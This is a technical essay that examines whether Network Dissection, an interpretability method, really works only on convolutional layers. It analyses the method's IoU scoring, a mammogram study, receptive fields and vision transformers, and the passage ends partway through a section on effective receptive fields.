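# Why unit dissection is restricted to convolutional layers, and what this leaves out in transformers and other networks

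## The claim that only convolutional layers can be dissected

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced an interpretability method for finding out what the individual parts of an image-recognition network respond to. The method takes one part at a time, finds the regions of many images where it is strongly active, and compares those regions with ones that people have labelled for concepts such as "lamp" or "grass". If the overlap is large enough, the part is named after the concept.

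Researchers who use unit dissection sometimes say that it works only on convolutional layers, because these layers preserve information about where things are in the image. This restriction mattered fairly little for some years, because convolutional layers made up most of every leading image network. Vision transformers, which a Google team introduced in 2020, contain hardly any, so dissection is of little use for them if the claim is true. If the claim instead rests on imprecise wording, researchers have been leaving out layers that they could have examined.

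### Layers, channels and maps

An image enters a network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. Every layer then computes new numbers from those of the layer below. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Long, Shelhamer and Darrell, 2014) describes the data in a convolutional network's layer as an array of size $h \times w \times d$, which is a grid of $h$ by $w$ positions with $d$ numbers at each position, one for each channel. The image has three channels, and a layer deep in the network may have hundreds or thousands.

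A convolutional layer does its work with filters, which are small blocks of learned weights. A filter connects to only a few neighbouring positions at a time, perhaps 5 × 5 in the example that the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives, and to all the channels at those positions. The layer multiplies the numbers there by the filter's weights, adds up the products, and writes down one result. Then it moves the filter along and does the same again. For filter $k$ and grid position $(i,j)$, leaving aside steps of more than one position, the result is

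$$a_k(i,j) = \varphi\Big(b_k + \sum_{u,v,c} w_k(u,v,c)\; x_c(i+u,\, j+v)\Big)$$

where $x_c$ is channel $c$ of the layer below, $u$ and $v$ run over the few positions under the filter, $b_k$ is a constant and $\varphi$ is a simple function, often one that sets negative numbers to zero. The weights $w_k$ do not depend on $i$ or $j$. Another textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), names this sharing of parameters across all locations as a main benefit of convolution, because it keeps the number of learned weights small.

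Each filter produces one channel, a grid of values called the activation map. A filter that responds to wheels will give high values at two places on the map when the image shows a bicycle. *D-Score* (2023), a paper on diagnosing faults in such networks, gives the standard explanation of why these places match the wheels' positions in the image. The filter moves over the input from left to right and top to bottom, so whatever is in the lower right of the input ends up in the lower right of the map. In dissection research, a "unit" is one such channel, or one neuron where a layer has no channels.

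The grid usually shrinks in later layers. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, the last convolutional layer has 256 channels on a 13 × 13 grid, so each grid position corresponds to a sizeable piece of the photograph. The part of the image that can affect a given value is called that value's receptive field.

A fully connected layer works on a different plan. Each of its units takes a weighted sum over every position and every channel of the layer below:

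$$y_k = \varphi\Big(b_k + \sum_{i,j,c} W_k(i,j,c)\; x_c(i,j)\Big)$$

A fully connected unit placed directly on AlexNet's last convolutional layer would have 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 weights and return a single number for the whole image. Because the unit sums over every position $(i,j)$, its output has no position index, so there is no grid of outputs to look at.

Global average pooling also produces a single number per unit, but more simply. It replaces each channel's activation map with the mean of its values, so a layer with 2,048 channels becomes a list of 2,048 numbers. GoogLeNet and ResNet, two later classifiers, do this just before their final layer, so their units have activation maps only up to that step.

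The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, the patch token, which has 768 numbers in ViT-Base, the smallest of the paper's three models. The network adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector that marks the token's place in the sequence. At the start of training, these embeddings carry no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network must learn the layout of the image from data. The sequence also includes a vector that belongs to no patch, the class token, which the network uses to make its final prediction.

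The 197 vectors then pass through twelve blocks, each with two parts. The attention part lets tokens exchange information. Token $i$ receives a weighted average $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ is a vector computed from token $j$ and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ depend on the tokens' contents. Each block computes several such averages in parallel. A token in the top left corner can draw on one in the bottom right as easily as on its neighbour. The feed-forward part processes each token separately with a small two-layer network that has 3,072 hidden units and uses the same weights for every token. Both parts add their result to the vector they started from rather than replacing it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe the attention layers as global and the feed-forward layers as local.

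The split between convolutional layers and the rest is not so simple. The small network in each transformer block applies the same weights at every position and looks at one position at a time, so it is formally a convolution with a filter one position wide. Each of its 3,072 hidden units has 196 values per image, one for each patch token, which can be arranged on a 14 × 14 grid. The result has the same form as an activation map from a convolutional layer. Whether it has the same meaning is harder to settle, because attention has mixed the tokens in every block up to that point.

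### The mammogram study

The restriction appears most plainly in a medical paper. In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) examined whether networks that detect breast cancer use the same visual signs as radiologists. They took four classifiers trained on ordinary photographs (AlexNet, VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152) and trained them further on the Digital Database for Screening Mammography, a public collection of 2,500 studies with two X-ray images of each breast. Whole mammograms were too large for the available memory, so the networks worked on overlapping patches a quarter of the mammogram's size. A patch counted as positive if it contained at least 30% of a cancerous lesion, or if a lesion covered at least 30% of the patch.

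All four networks learned the task reasonably well. Wu and colleagues measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen positive patch a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. On the validation images, AlexNet reached 0.863, ResNet-152 0.876, Inception-v3 0.881 and VGG-16 0.893.

Wu and colleagues took units from the last convolutional layer of each network, and also from the second-to-last one in the very deep ResNet-152. They said they chose late layers because these hold more abstract features, which are more likely to match a radiologist's vocabulary. They chose convolutional layers because the unit visualisation in Network Dissection, they wrote, "applies only to convolutional network layers due to their maintenance of spatial information". They introduced this claim with "Note that" and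 gave no reference or experiment to support it.

In Bau and colleagues' original method, a computer compares each unit's map with concept masks, the sets of pixels that people have labelled as showing a concept. The mammogram team used human readers instead. For each unit, they recorded its highest activation on every patch, sorted the patches by that score, and showed the readers the top ones with the strongly active region highlighted. The readers were two radiologists who specialise in breast imaging and one medical physicist, and all three also co-wrote the paper. They went through lists of 40 to 50 units from a network, said whether they recognised anything and, if so, described it.

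The team compared 134 annotated units from the four networks with BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary American radiologists use to report breast findings. Every network had units for advanced cancers, large benign masses and several kinds of obvious calcification. Many units detected subtler signs, such as spiculation (spikes radiating from a mass), breast density and distorted tissue structure. The training labels were only "positive" or "negative", so the networks learned these categories without labels for them. Other units had no clear connection with cancer, or responded to several things, such as both masses and calcifications.

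This is decent evidence that some late convolutional units match medical concepts. It is weaker evidence of how many do, because the comparison was qualitative, the study reported no count of matches, and the team chose the units partly because their top patches mostly showed cancer. The study provides no evidence for or against the claim that only convolutional layers can be dissected. The team could have tested this, since AlexNet and VGG-16 both have fully connected layers above the convolutional ones, but they didn't show the readers any units from those layers.

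It would not have been hard to try the method on fully connected units. Sorting patches by a unit's highest activation requires one number per patch, which a fully connected unit provides. Only the highlighted region would have been missing. The study doesn't show how much the readers relied on the highlights and how much on seeing a row of similar patches.

*DeepMiner* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with several of the same authors, drops the argument about space. It again studied mammograms and used only the last convolutional layer, this time of ResNet-152. From that layer's 2,048 units, the researchers picked the 60 that most often had a strong influence on the network's decisions, and at least one expert found a nameable medical phenomenon in 45 of them. The paper says it chose this layer because it most likely contains high-level concepts. That is a reason to prefer late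 layers, but it does not rule out a fully connected layer, which comes later still.

### Where the claim comes from

Before dissection was introduced, Long and colleagues wrote in 2014 that fully connected layers "throw away spatial coordinates". They immediately added that such a layer can also be viewed as a convolution whose filter covers its entire input. Converted this way, the layer produces a grid of outputs when run on a larger image. They wanted to turn classifiers into networks that label every pixel, so they treated the loss of coordinates as a problem to work around.

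A year later, in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) wrote that convolutional units can locate objects without any training on object positions, but that this ability "is lost when fully-connected layers are used for classification". They replaced the fully connected layers in several networks with global average pooling and one final layer, then computed a map for each class as a weighted sum of the last convolutional layer's activation maps. Their best network was trained only on image-level labels, yet its top-5 localisation error on a standard test was 37.1%, compared with 34.2% for an AlexNet trained on object positions. This is evidence that convolutional maps, at least in combination, can show where an object is. They also criticised earlier studies for analysing only the convolutional layers and so "painting an incomplete picture".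 Bolei Zhou, the first author, later co-wrote both *Network Dissection* and the mammogram study.

Later papers copied their wording from *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which describes a popular technique for showing which image regions count towards a network's decision. Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that "convolutional features naturally retain spatial information which is lost in fully-connected layers". This was their reason for using the last convolutional layer, which they expected to offer the best compromise between abstract content and spatial detail. They did not present it as a limit on what can be explained, and a few lines later they called the technique generic enough to visualise any activation in a deep network.

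The sentence has become a stock justification in applied work. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *A Gradient Mapping Guided Explainable Deep Neural Network for Extracapsular Extension Identification*, a study of head and neck CT scans, repeat it almost word for word, but change it to say that the information is "mostly lost". Abbasniya, Sheikholeslamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Classification of Breast Tumours Based on Histopathology Images Using Deep Features*, say that convolutional layers naturally preserve this information. Both teams used the sentence to justify applying Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer. It is adequate for that purpose, but neither team tested it.

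Interpretability researchers tend to state the claim more carefully. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, call Network Dissection and a successor method "primarily applicable to convolutional neurons". *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) describes its use on newer architectures, such as image-generating diffusion models, as unexplored. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, list "conv." in a table as the kind of neuron Network Dissection handles, but the same table marks the method as model-agnostic. Saying that dissection cannot work outside convolutional layers is different from saying that it works mainly on them or that nobody has tried it elsewhere, but the literature shifts between these claims with little acknowledgement.

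Grad-CAM, a related technique, is now also used on transformers. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) explains Grad-CAM in terms of the spatial information in the final convolutional layer, then applies it to vision transformers by reshaping the token activations into a spatial map, which it describes as common practice.

Bau and colleagues set out to study convolutional networks, defined their score for "every individual convolutional unit", and remarked that the method can probe any convolutional layer. In doing so they described the scope of their study, but never argued that the method had to be restricted to those layers. The claim that only convolutional layers can be dissected came later, and was justified by the need for spatial structure.

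### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises, and the sections that follow test each of them.

1. **Dissection needs an activation map for each unit.** This is plainly so for the original scoring, which compares regions with regions. It is much less plain for the broader aim of finding out what a unit responds to, as the sorting of mammogram patches shows.

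2. **The map must correspond to image regions.** A grid of numbers is not enough. The value at a grid position has to reflect what lies at that position in the image, a property that can be named spatial correspondence. Without it, an overlap between a map and a concept mask would mean nothing.

3. **Convolutional layers supply such maps.** The sliding filter guarantees that the values come out in the right order. It does not guarantee that a value deep in the network depends only, or even mainly, on the piece of image beneath it.

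4. **Other layers do not.** In 2018 "other layers" meant, for most image classifiers, fully connected layers and the outputs of global pooling, which have no grid at all. Since 2020 the phrase has also had to cover the layers of vision transformers, which have a grid of patch tokens and a class token that sits outside it.

Excluding other layers is justified if and only if dissection requires a map with spatial correspondence and those layers lack one. This does not depend on how good convolutional layers are.

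## How Network Dissection uses the position of a unit's activity

The first two premises are claims about a particular algorithm, so one can check them by asking at each step whether a value's position in the map matters. In most steps, the position doesn't matter.

### The labelled images

Dissection needs images in which people have already marked the concepts. In 2017, Bau and colleagues merged five collections of such images into Broden, the "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset". It has about 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts, each an English word with at least ten example images. They merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as "left" and "top", and allowed several labels per pixel, so a pixel on a black cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

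| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | the whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | marked pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | marked pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | marked pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | the whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | marked pixels |

The counts add up to 1,376, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. The last column matters most for the argument about space. If a photograph has the scene label "kitchen", every pixel counts as kitchen, including any that show a cat.

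### From activation map to name

The algorithm has six steps.

1. **Collect the maps.** The network processes every Broden image once, and the program stores the activation map $A_k(x)$ of unit $k$ for each image $x$. This requires no training and no gradients.

2. **Set a threshold.** For each unit, the program finds the level $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% of its values exceed, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$. It pools the values from all positions in all images to do this. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, 60,000 images with 169 positions each give about ten million values, of which some 50,000 pass. Position plays no part, because a value counts the same wherever it comes from.

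3. **Enlarge the map.** A 13 × 13 map is much coarser than the concept masks, so the program scales it up to their resolution. It places each value at the centre of that value's receptive field and fills in the pixels between by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the nearest values. This step does use position. It also assumes that a value belongs at the centre of its receptive field.

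4. **Make a mask.** Every pixel where the enlarged map $S_k(x)$ reaches $T_k$ goes into the binary mask $M_k(x)$. The program decides this one pixel at a time, so the mask inherits its positions from the previous step and adds nothing to them.

5. **Compare with the concept.** If $L_c(x)$ is the mask of concept $c$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

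The sums include only images that have some label in the same category as $c$. Many Broden images have no texture label, for instance, and including them would unfairly lower a texture unit's score. The score depends on position because a pixel adds to the numerator only if it lies in both sets.

6. **Pick a name.** The unit takes the name of its highest-scoring concept, and counts as a detector for it if the IoU exceeds 0.04. To compare layers, Bau and colleagues counted the different concepts that had at least one detector, which they called "unique detectors".

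Position therefore matters in two of the six steps. Enlarging the map requires knowing which values are neighbours. Comparing the mask with the label requires only that the same place in each refer to the same part of the image, so scrambling the pixels of both in the same way would not change the IoU.

The placement in step 3 is approximate. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) warn in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended account of the method, that some units may not be centred in their receptive fields, which would shift their maps by a few pixels. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a faster version of the code, also gives slightly different results because it enlarges the maps with a different interpolation function.

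The IoU formula does not involve spatial position. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats it as a comparison of two lists, one recording where the unit is active and the other where the concept is present. The entries can be pixels or whole images. In the paper's example, a unit is active on images of two dogs and a cat and inactive on images of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Its IoU is 1 with "pet", 0.67 with "dog" and 0.5 with "animal", all calculated without a map. The first premise is therefore true of the comparison with pixel labels but not of IoU in general, which can be calculated even for a unit with a single value per image.

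### What happens when the positions are shuffled

Take two images of 1,000 pixels each. In the first, the unit's mask covers 40 pixels, the concept covers 50, and they share 30. In the second, the mask covers 10 pixels, the concept 30, and they share 5. The unions are 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 and 10 + 30 − 5 = 35, so

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{30 + 5}{60 + 35} = \frac{35}{95} \approx 0.37$$

Averaging the two images' separate scores, 0.50 and 0.14, would give 0.32 instead. Adding up the pixels first gives more weight to images with large areas.

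Suppose someone shuffles the values within each map, using a new random order for every image. This removes only the link between values and their positions. The threshold stays the same because the pool of values is the same. The unit's mean and highest activation on each image also stay the same, so the list of top patches that Wu and colleagues showed their radiologists would not change.

In the example, after shuffling, the expected overlap between the mask and the concept is 40 × 50 / 1,000 = 2 pixels in the first image and 0.3 pixels in the second, ignoring the effects of interpolation. The IoU drops from 0.37 to 2.3/127.7, or about 0.02. In a more typical case, where the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covers 10% of every image, the expected overlap is 0.05% of the pixels and the union is 10.45%, which gives an IoU of about 0.005. The difference between a unit's real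 score and its shuffled score measures the contribution of spatial correspondence.

The shuffled score can still be well above 0.005, because shuffling within images doesn't change which images activate the unit. Suppose the concept appears in only a quarter of the images and fills 40% of each, so it still covers 10% of all pixels, and the unit is active only in those images. After shuffling, 40% of the unit's mask still lands on the concept, and the IoU is about 0.02. Perfect placement would raise it to 0.05. In this case, a good part of the score comes from the unit being active in the right images, which doesn't require a map whose positions correspond to positions in the image.

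### Why large concepts score low

The figure of 0.05 for perfect placement looks odd, since a perfect IoU is supposed to be 1. It follows from the threshold. The overlap can't be larger than the mask, and the union can't be smaller than the concept. If the mask covers a share $p$ of the pixels and the concept a larger share $q$, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{p}{q}$$

With $p$ fixed at 0.5%, a concept that covers 10% of the pixels can't score above 0.05, even if every active pixel lies on it. The cut-off of 0.04 therefore means very different things for small and large concepts:

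| Concept's share of pixels | IoU by chance | Highest possible IoU | Share of the mask that must lie on the concept to reach 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.003 | 1 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.003 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.005 | 0.025 | out of reach |

These figures are based on a mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels that enter the sum, but the share can be different. The workshop paper *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* explains that the threshold selects 0.5% of the pixels over the entire data set, while the IoU uses only the images labelled for the concept's category. For example, Broden has 47 textures with about 140 images each, so about 6,600 images, or 11% of the data set, have texture labels. If a unit is active only on those images, its mask covers about 4.5% of their pixels. This is more than a single texture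 covers, so the ceiling no longer applies.

This exception doesn't apply to colours, because every pixel in Broden has a colour label. The average colour covers a ninth to a twelfth of the data set, so a unit's IoU score for it can't exceed about 0.055. If a colour covers more than an eighth of all pixels, a unit can't reach 0.04 for it, however closely the unit's activity matches that colour.

Zhou and colleagues varied the threshold between 0.25% and 4% in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. With looser thresholds, more units were named after colours, textures and other generic concepts. One unit that responded to horses and another that responded to paintings were both named "brown". They preferred 0.5% because it brings out specific concepts, but the name then describes only the top of the unit's range. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*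 (2023) divides the range into five bands and explains each separately, using logical combinations of concepts. Widening the top band beyond Network Dissection's range left the IoU unchanged and raised the share of the unit's activity that the explanation covers.

### Concepts that fill the whole image

For scenes and textures the ceiling matters less than something simpler. The label covers either all of an image or none of it. The overlap in a labelled image is then the entire mask, wherever it lies, and in an unlabelled image it is zero. If $N$ is the number of pixels in an image, the score becomes

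$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_{\text{labelled}} |M_k(x)|}{\sum_{\text{labelled}} N + \sum_{\text{other}} |M_k(x)|}$$

A unit's score for a scene or texture depends only on how many pixels are active in each image. Shuffling the pixels within a finished mask would not change the score. Broden has 468 scenes and 47 textures, so the original method already works without localising anything for more than a third of the dataset's category entries. An activation map is a convenient way to get the pixel count, but any other per-image measure of the unit's activity could replace that count.

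The second premise therefore holds for objects, parts, materials and colours, but not for scenes and textures. For example, a fully connected unit that responded to kitchens would, in principle, be no harder to score than a convolutional one.

### How good the names are

Bau and colleagues tested how well these names fit the units of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, using raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each unit, the raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and voted on whether a word or phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had looked at the same units in an earlier study, and the raters did not know which were which.

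| Layer | Units that people could interpret | Human phrase judged descriptive | Network Dissection's name judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The 71% at conv5, the last convolutional layer, is decent but applies only to units that people could interpret, so it amounts to about 138 of the layer's 256 units. Bau and colleagues attribute the weak result at conv1 to Broden, whose colours and textures match only a minority of the simple patterns that early units respond to.

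The extended paper breaks these ratings down by type of concept. At conv5, ratings were highest for scenes (86%, from 21 units) and lowest for textures (39%, from 23 units), with objects in between at 75%. Scenes and textures are the two categories without localised labels. The samples are small, but they don't suggest that names become unreliable simply because the score doesn't depend on position.

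In a second experiment, Bau and colleagues tested whether single units are the right things to name. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of the same layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all the old ones. A rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it. If concepts were spread evenly over all directions, the mixtures should have matched as many concepts as the original units did, but they matched 80% fewer unique concepts. Partial rotations caused smaller losses.

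Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets and found a drop in both. To check that the rotated layer was still usable, they retrained the layers above it. The network then classified 51.7% of scenes correctly, compared with 51.9% with an unrotated layer.

The rotation complements the shuffling by mixing the channels in the same way at every grid position without moving anything between positions. The rotated maps therefore have as much spatial correspondence as the originals. Most of the detectors still vanished, so spatial correspondence alone is not enough to make a unit nameable.

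The 80% figure does not hold for every network. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, repeated the rotation on three networks. The share of interpretable units fell in an ordinary ResNet-50, as before, but not in a ResNet-50 without the function that sets negative values to zero at the end of each block. It rose in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also has no function at that point. Both of the last two networks had far fewer interpretable units than the ordinary ResNet-50 before rotation. Godfrey and colleagues argue that individual channels are special because such a function acts on each one separately. If they are right, whether a layer has such a function may matter as much for dissection as whether it is convolutional.

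### The 2020 version

Bau, Zhu and colleagues changed the method in three ways in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). They replaced Broden's fixed labels with a segmentation model, a network that marks the pixels belonging to each concept in any image it receives. They raised the share of active positions from 0.5% to 1%, which doubles the ceiling for large concepts. They also scored units against 1,825 objects, parts, materials and colours, and left out scenes and textures. All the remaining concepts have a location, and some are as specific as the left half of an object, so the new version relies on position more than the old one.

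The segmentation model's own mean IoU is only 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials, but these errors may not matter much for naming units. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) compares human masks with those from several segmentation models, again using combinations of concepts as explanations. In one band of activation, the mean IoU was 0.294 with human masks and between 0.306 and 0.316 with the models' masks.

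The main test case was VGG-16, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Bau and colleagues dissected all 13 of its convolutional layers and left out the three fully connected layers that follow. They gave no reason, but their notation defines a unit as something that "outputs a signal at every image position", which excludes units in fully connected layers. In the last convolutional layer, the 512 units matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

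### Low scores and the question of function

Freiesleben (2023) objects in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that the best examples reach an IoU of about 30% and that the 4% cut-off is unexplained. Even in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of the units pass that cut-off. He also argues that a unit represents a concept only if removing it disturbs what the network does with that concept, and an overlap score can't measure that effect.

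The first complaint is partly right. The good units that Bau and colleagues selected for their project page have scores from 0.058 to 0.293, the highest for a train unit in ResNet-152. But IoU is a harsh measure. If mask and concept are the same size, an IoU of 0.293 means that they share 45% of their area. The threshold also holds scores down for large concepts, and even a purpose-built segmentation model scores only 23.4% on objects. For a concept that covers 10% of the pixels, a score of 0.04 is close to the maximum. For one that covers 1%, the same score means that seven-eighths of the unit's active area lies outside the concept, so calling the unit a detector is generous. Bau and colleagues said that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. That supports their comparisons between networks, but gives little support for the name of any single unit.

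IoU is a fairly good measure. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring explanations. In one test they deleted half of a concept's labels, in another they added as many false ones, and each time they checked whether the score fell. IoU was one of only five measures that passed both tests. However, correlation was better at identifying the right explanation for units whose concept was known in advance, scoring 0.88 against 0.81 for IoU.

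A high IoU also doesn't mean that a unit's activity shows which images contain the object. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) took the unit with the highest dissection score for "bus" in each of three networks and measured its responses to whole photographs. Buses activated these units more than other things did on average, but the responses overlapped a great deal. Buses made up less than 75% of the 60 most activating images for each unit, so none met the standard that earlier research had set for an object detector. Gale and colleagues therefore call the dissection measure misleading.

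The 2020 paper's result for an airplane unit in VGG-16 is compatible with this finding, although it seems to show the opposite. The unit's IoU was only 9.0%, yet a threshold on its highest activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on airplanes and on everything else. The unit therefore carries information about airplanes, but it would be a very poor airplane detector on its own because only two of the 1,000 classes in that test are airplanes. If it is right 85.6% of the time on both groups, false alarms from the other 998 classes far outnumber the hits, and only about one in 85 of the images it flags shows an airplane.

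Freiesleben's point about function was fair to the 2017 paper, which removed no units. He also discusses a follow-up, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), which found that removing one unit hardly affects overall accuracy but significantly lowers accuracy on a few classes. He puts the average loss for a class at around 8%, which he finds unconvincing. He does not discuss the stronger removal experiments from 2020.

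Bau and colleagues forced chosen units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer to output zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell one type of scene from all the others, where chance accuracy is 50%. For ski resorts, the intact network's accuracy was 81.4%. Removing the four most important units, which dissection had labelled as snow, mountains, houses and trees, cut it to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%. Accuracy at classifying scenes among all 365 types barely changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they kept only those 20 units and removed the other 492, the network still recognised ski resorts with 77.7% accuracy. Removing the top 20 units for each scene type in turn left an average accuracy of 53.0% at telling that type from the others.

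So small groups of units do have specific functions, but this doesn't quite show that the functions match the units' names, because the researchers chose the units by their effect on accuracy, not by their IoU. The support for the names is indirect. The names of the four ski-resort units make sense, and units that mattered to more scenes tended to have higher IoU scores. It also took 20 units to bring accuracy on a class down to chance, which fits Freiesleben's view that networks spread concepts over many units better than it fits the idea of one unit per concept.

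The experiments on a generator of church pictures come closer to what he asks for. In these, Bau and colleagues did choose units by IoU. Removing the 20 units that best matched "tree" reduced the area of trees by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures and left buildings and other objects unchanged. A generator is not a classifier, so this doesn't show that a tree unit in VGG-16 has the same role.

The generator also provides direct evidence for the second premise, that positions in a map correspond to positions in an image. Bau and colleagues switched on 20 door units at one position in the layer's 8 × 8 grid. In three of the four cases they illustrate, a door appeared at the corresponding place in the picture, in a size and style that suited the building. In the fourth, the position was on a tree, and no door appeared.

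## What it means for a layer to preserve spatial information

The door experiment worked because positions in the generator's grid corresponded to places in the picture. Researchers may mean this correspondence when they say that convolutional layers "preserve spatial information", but the phrase covers at least three different properties, and a layer can have some of them without the others.

### Grid, locality and recoverable layout

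A layer has a *grid* if each of its units has one value for every cell of a grid laid over the image. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, for example, each unit is a channel with 14 × 14 values. A layer whose units each have a single value per image has no grid.

A layer has *locality* if each value in its grid depends mainly on the pixels near that value's cell. Locality is a matter of degree, and a grid can lack it entirely. For example, a grid has no locality if every cell contains the average brightness of the whole image. A grid and locality together give the spatial correspondence that dissection relies on.

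A layer has *recoverable layout* if someone can work out from all its values what was in the image and roughly where. Unlike the other two properties, this one belongs to the layer as a whole and not to any single unit.

Comparing a unit with pixel labels requires a grid and locality. Recoverable layout is neither necessary nor sufficient, although it is the property that "preserving information" most naturally describes. If a layer had only one channel, which was high on dogs and zero everywhere else, its map would fit the dog masks well, but nobody could reconstruct the rest of the photograph from it. If a layer only rearranged the image's pixels in a fixed random order, anyone who knew the order could restore the photograph exactly, but the value in a cell would have nothing to do with that part of the image, and the IoU would fall to chance.

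### Convolutional layers and the receptive field

Convolutional layers have a grid by construction. They also have a property called translation equivariance, which means that when the image shifts, the map shifts with it. If neighbouring cells are $S$ pixels apart and $T_d$ stands for a shift by $d$ positions, then

$$a_k(T_{Sd}\,x) = T_d\,a_k(x)$$

This holds because convolution and pooling depend only on relative coordinates, as Long and colleagues point out. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, $S$ is 16, so the rule applies only to shifts by multiples of 16 pixels, and only away from the image's borders.

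A layer can be equivariant, meaning that its map shifts when the image shifts, without being local. For example, a map that repeats one number in every cell is equivariant because shifting it changes nothing. The usual argument, that a convolution slides the same filter across the image, shows that the map moves with the image, but not that each value reflects the part of the image at its position. That depends on how much of the image can affect the value.

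Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a simple way to work this out. Start with a single value in the layer of interest, so $r_L = 1$, and go down one layer at a time:

$$r_{l-1} = s_l\, r_l + (k_l - s_l)$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter in layer $l$, $s_l$ is the number of positions it moves at each step, and $r_0$ is the width of the receptive field in pixels. Solving the recursion gives

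$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Each layer $l$, with kernel width $k_l$, widens the receptive field by $k_l - 1$ positions in the layer's input. The distance in pixels between adjacent positions there is the product of the strides of all earlier layers.

In VGG-16, for example, the convolutional filters are 3 × 3 and move one position at a time (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*). After each of the network's five blocks, a pooling layer keeps the largest value in every 2 × 2 square, which halves the grid's height and width.

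| Block | Convolutional layers | Pixels per position | Added by convolutions | Field after them | Added by pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 24 | 40 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 48 | 92 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 16 | 96 | 196 | 16 |

The last convolutional layer, conv5_3, has a receptive field of 196 × 196 pixels on a 224 × 224 image. A cell near the middle of its map can depend on 77% of the image. The fields of neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart, so they overlap by 92%. If every pixel in the field counted equally, the map would be too blurred to outline an object.

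Deeper networks don't have even this limit. Araujo and colleagues list receptive fields of 483 pixels for ResNet-50, 1,311 for Inception-v3 and 1,507 for ResNet-152 at the end of their convolutional layers. Their formulas for field position show that even a corner cell's field in ResNet-50 covers all of a 224-pixel image, so convolution doesn't guarantee locality in the last layers of these networks. The highest-scoring unit that Bau and colleagues showed on their project page came from ResNet-152, and the mammogram team used both ResNet-152 and Inception-v3.

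### Why late maps are local anyway

Late convolutional maps can still outline objects because some pixels in a receptive field affect the output much more than others. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a pixel's influence by the derivative $\partial y_{0,0} / \partial x_{i,j}$, the rate at which the central value of a map changes with pixel $(i,j)$. The effective receptive field is the region whose pixels have appreciable influence.

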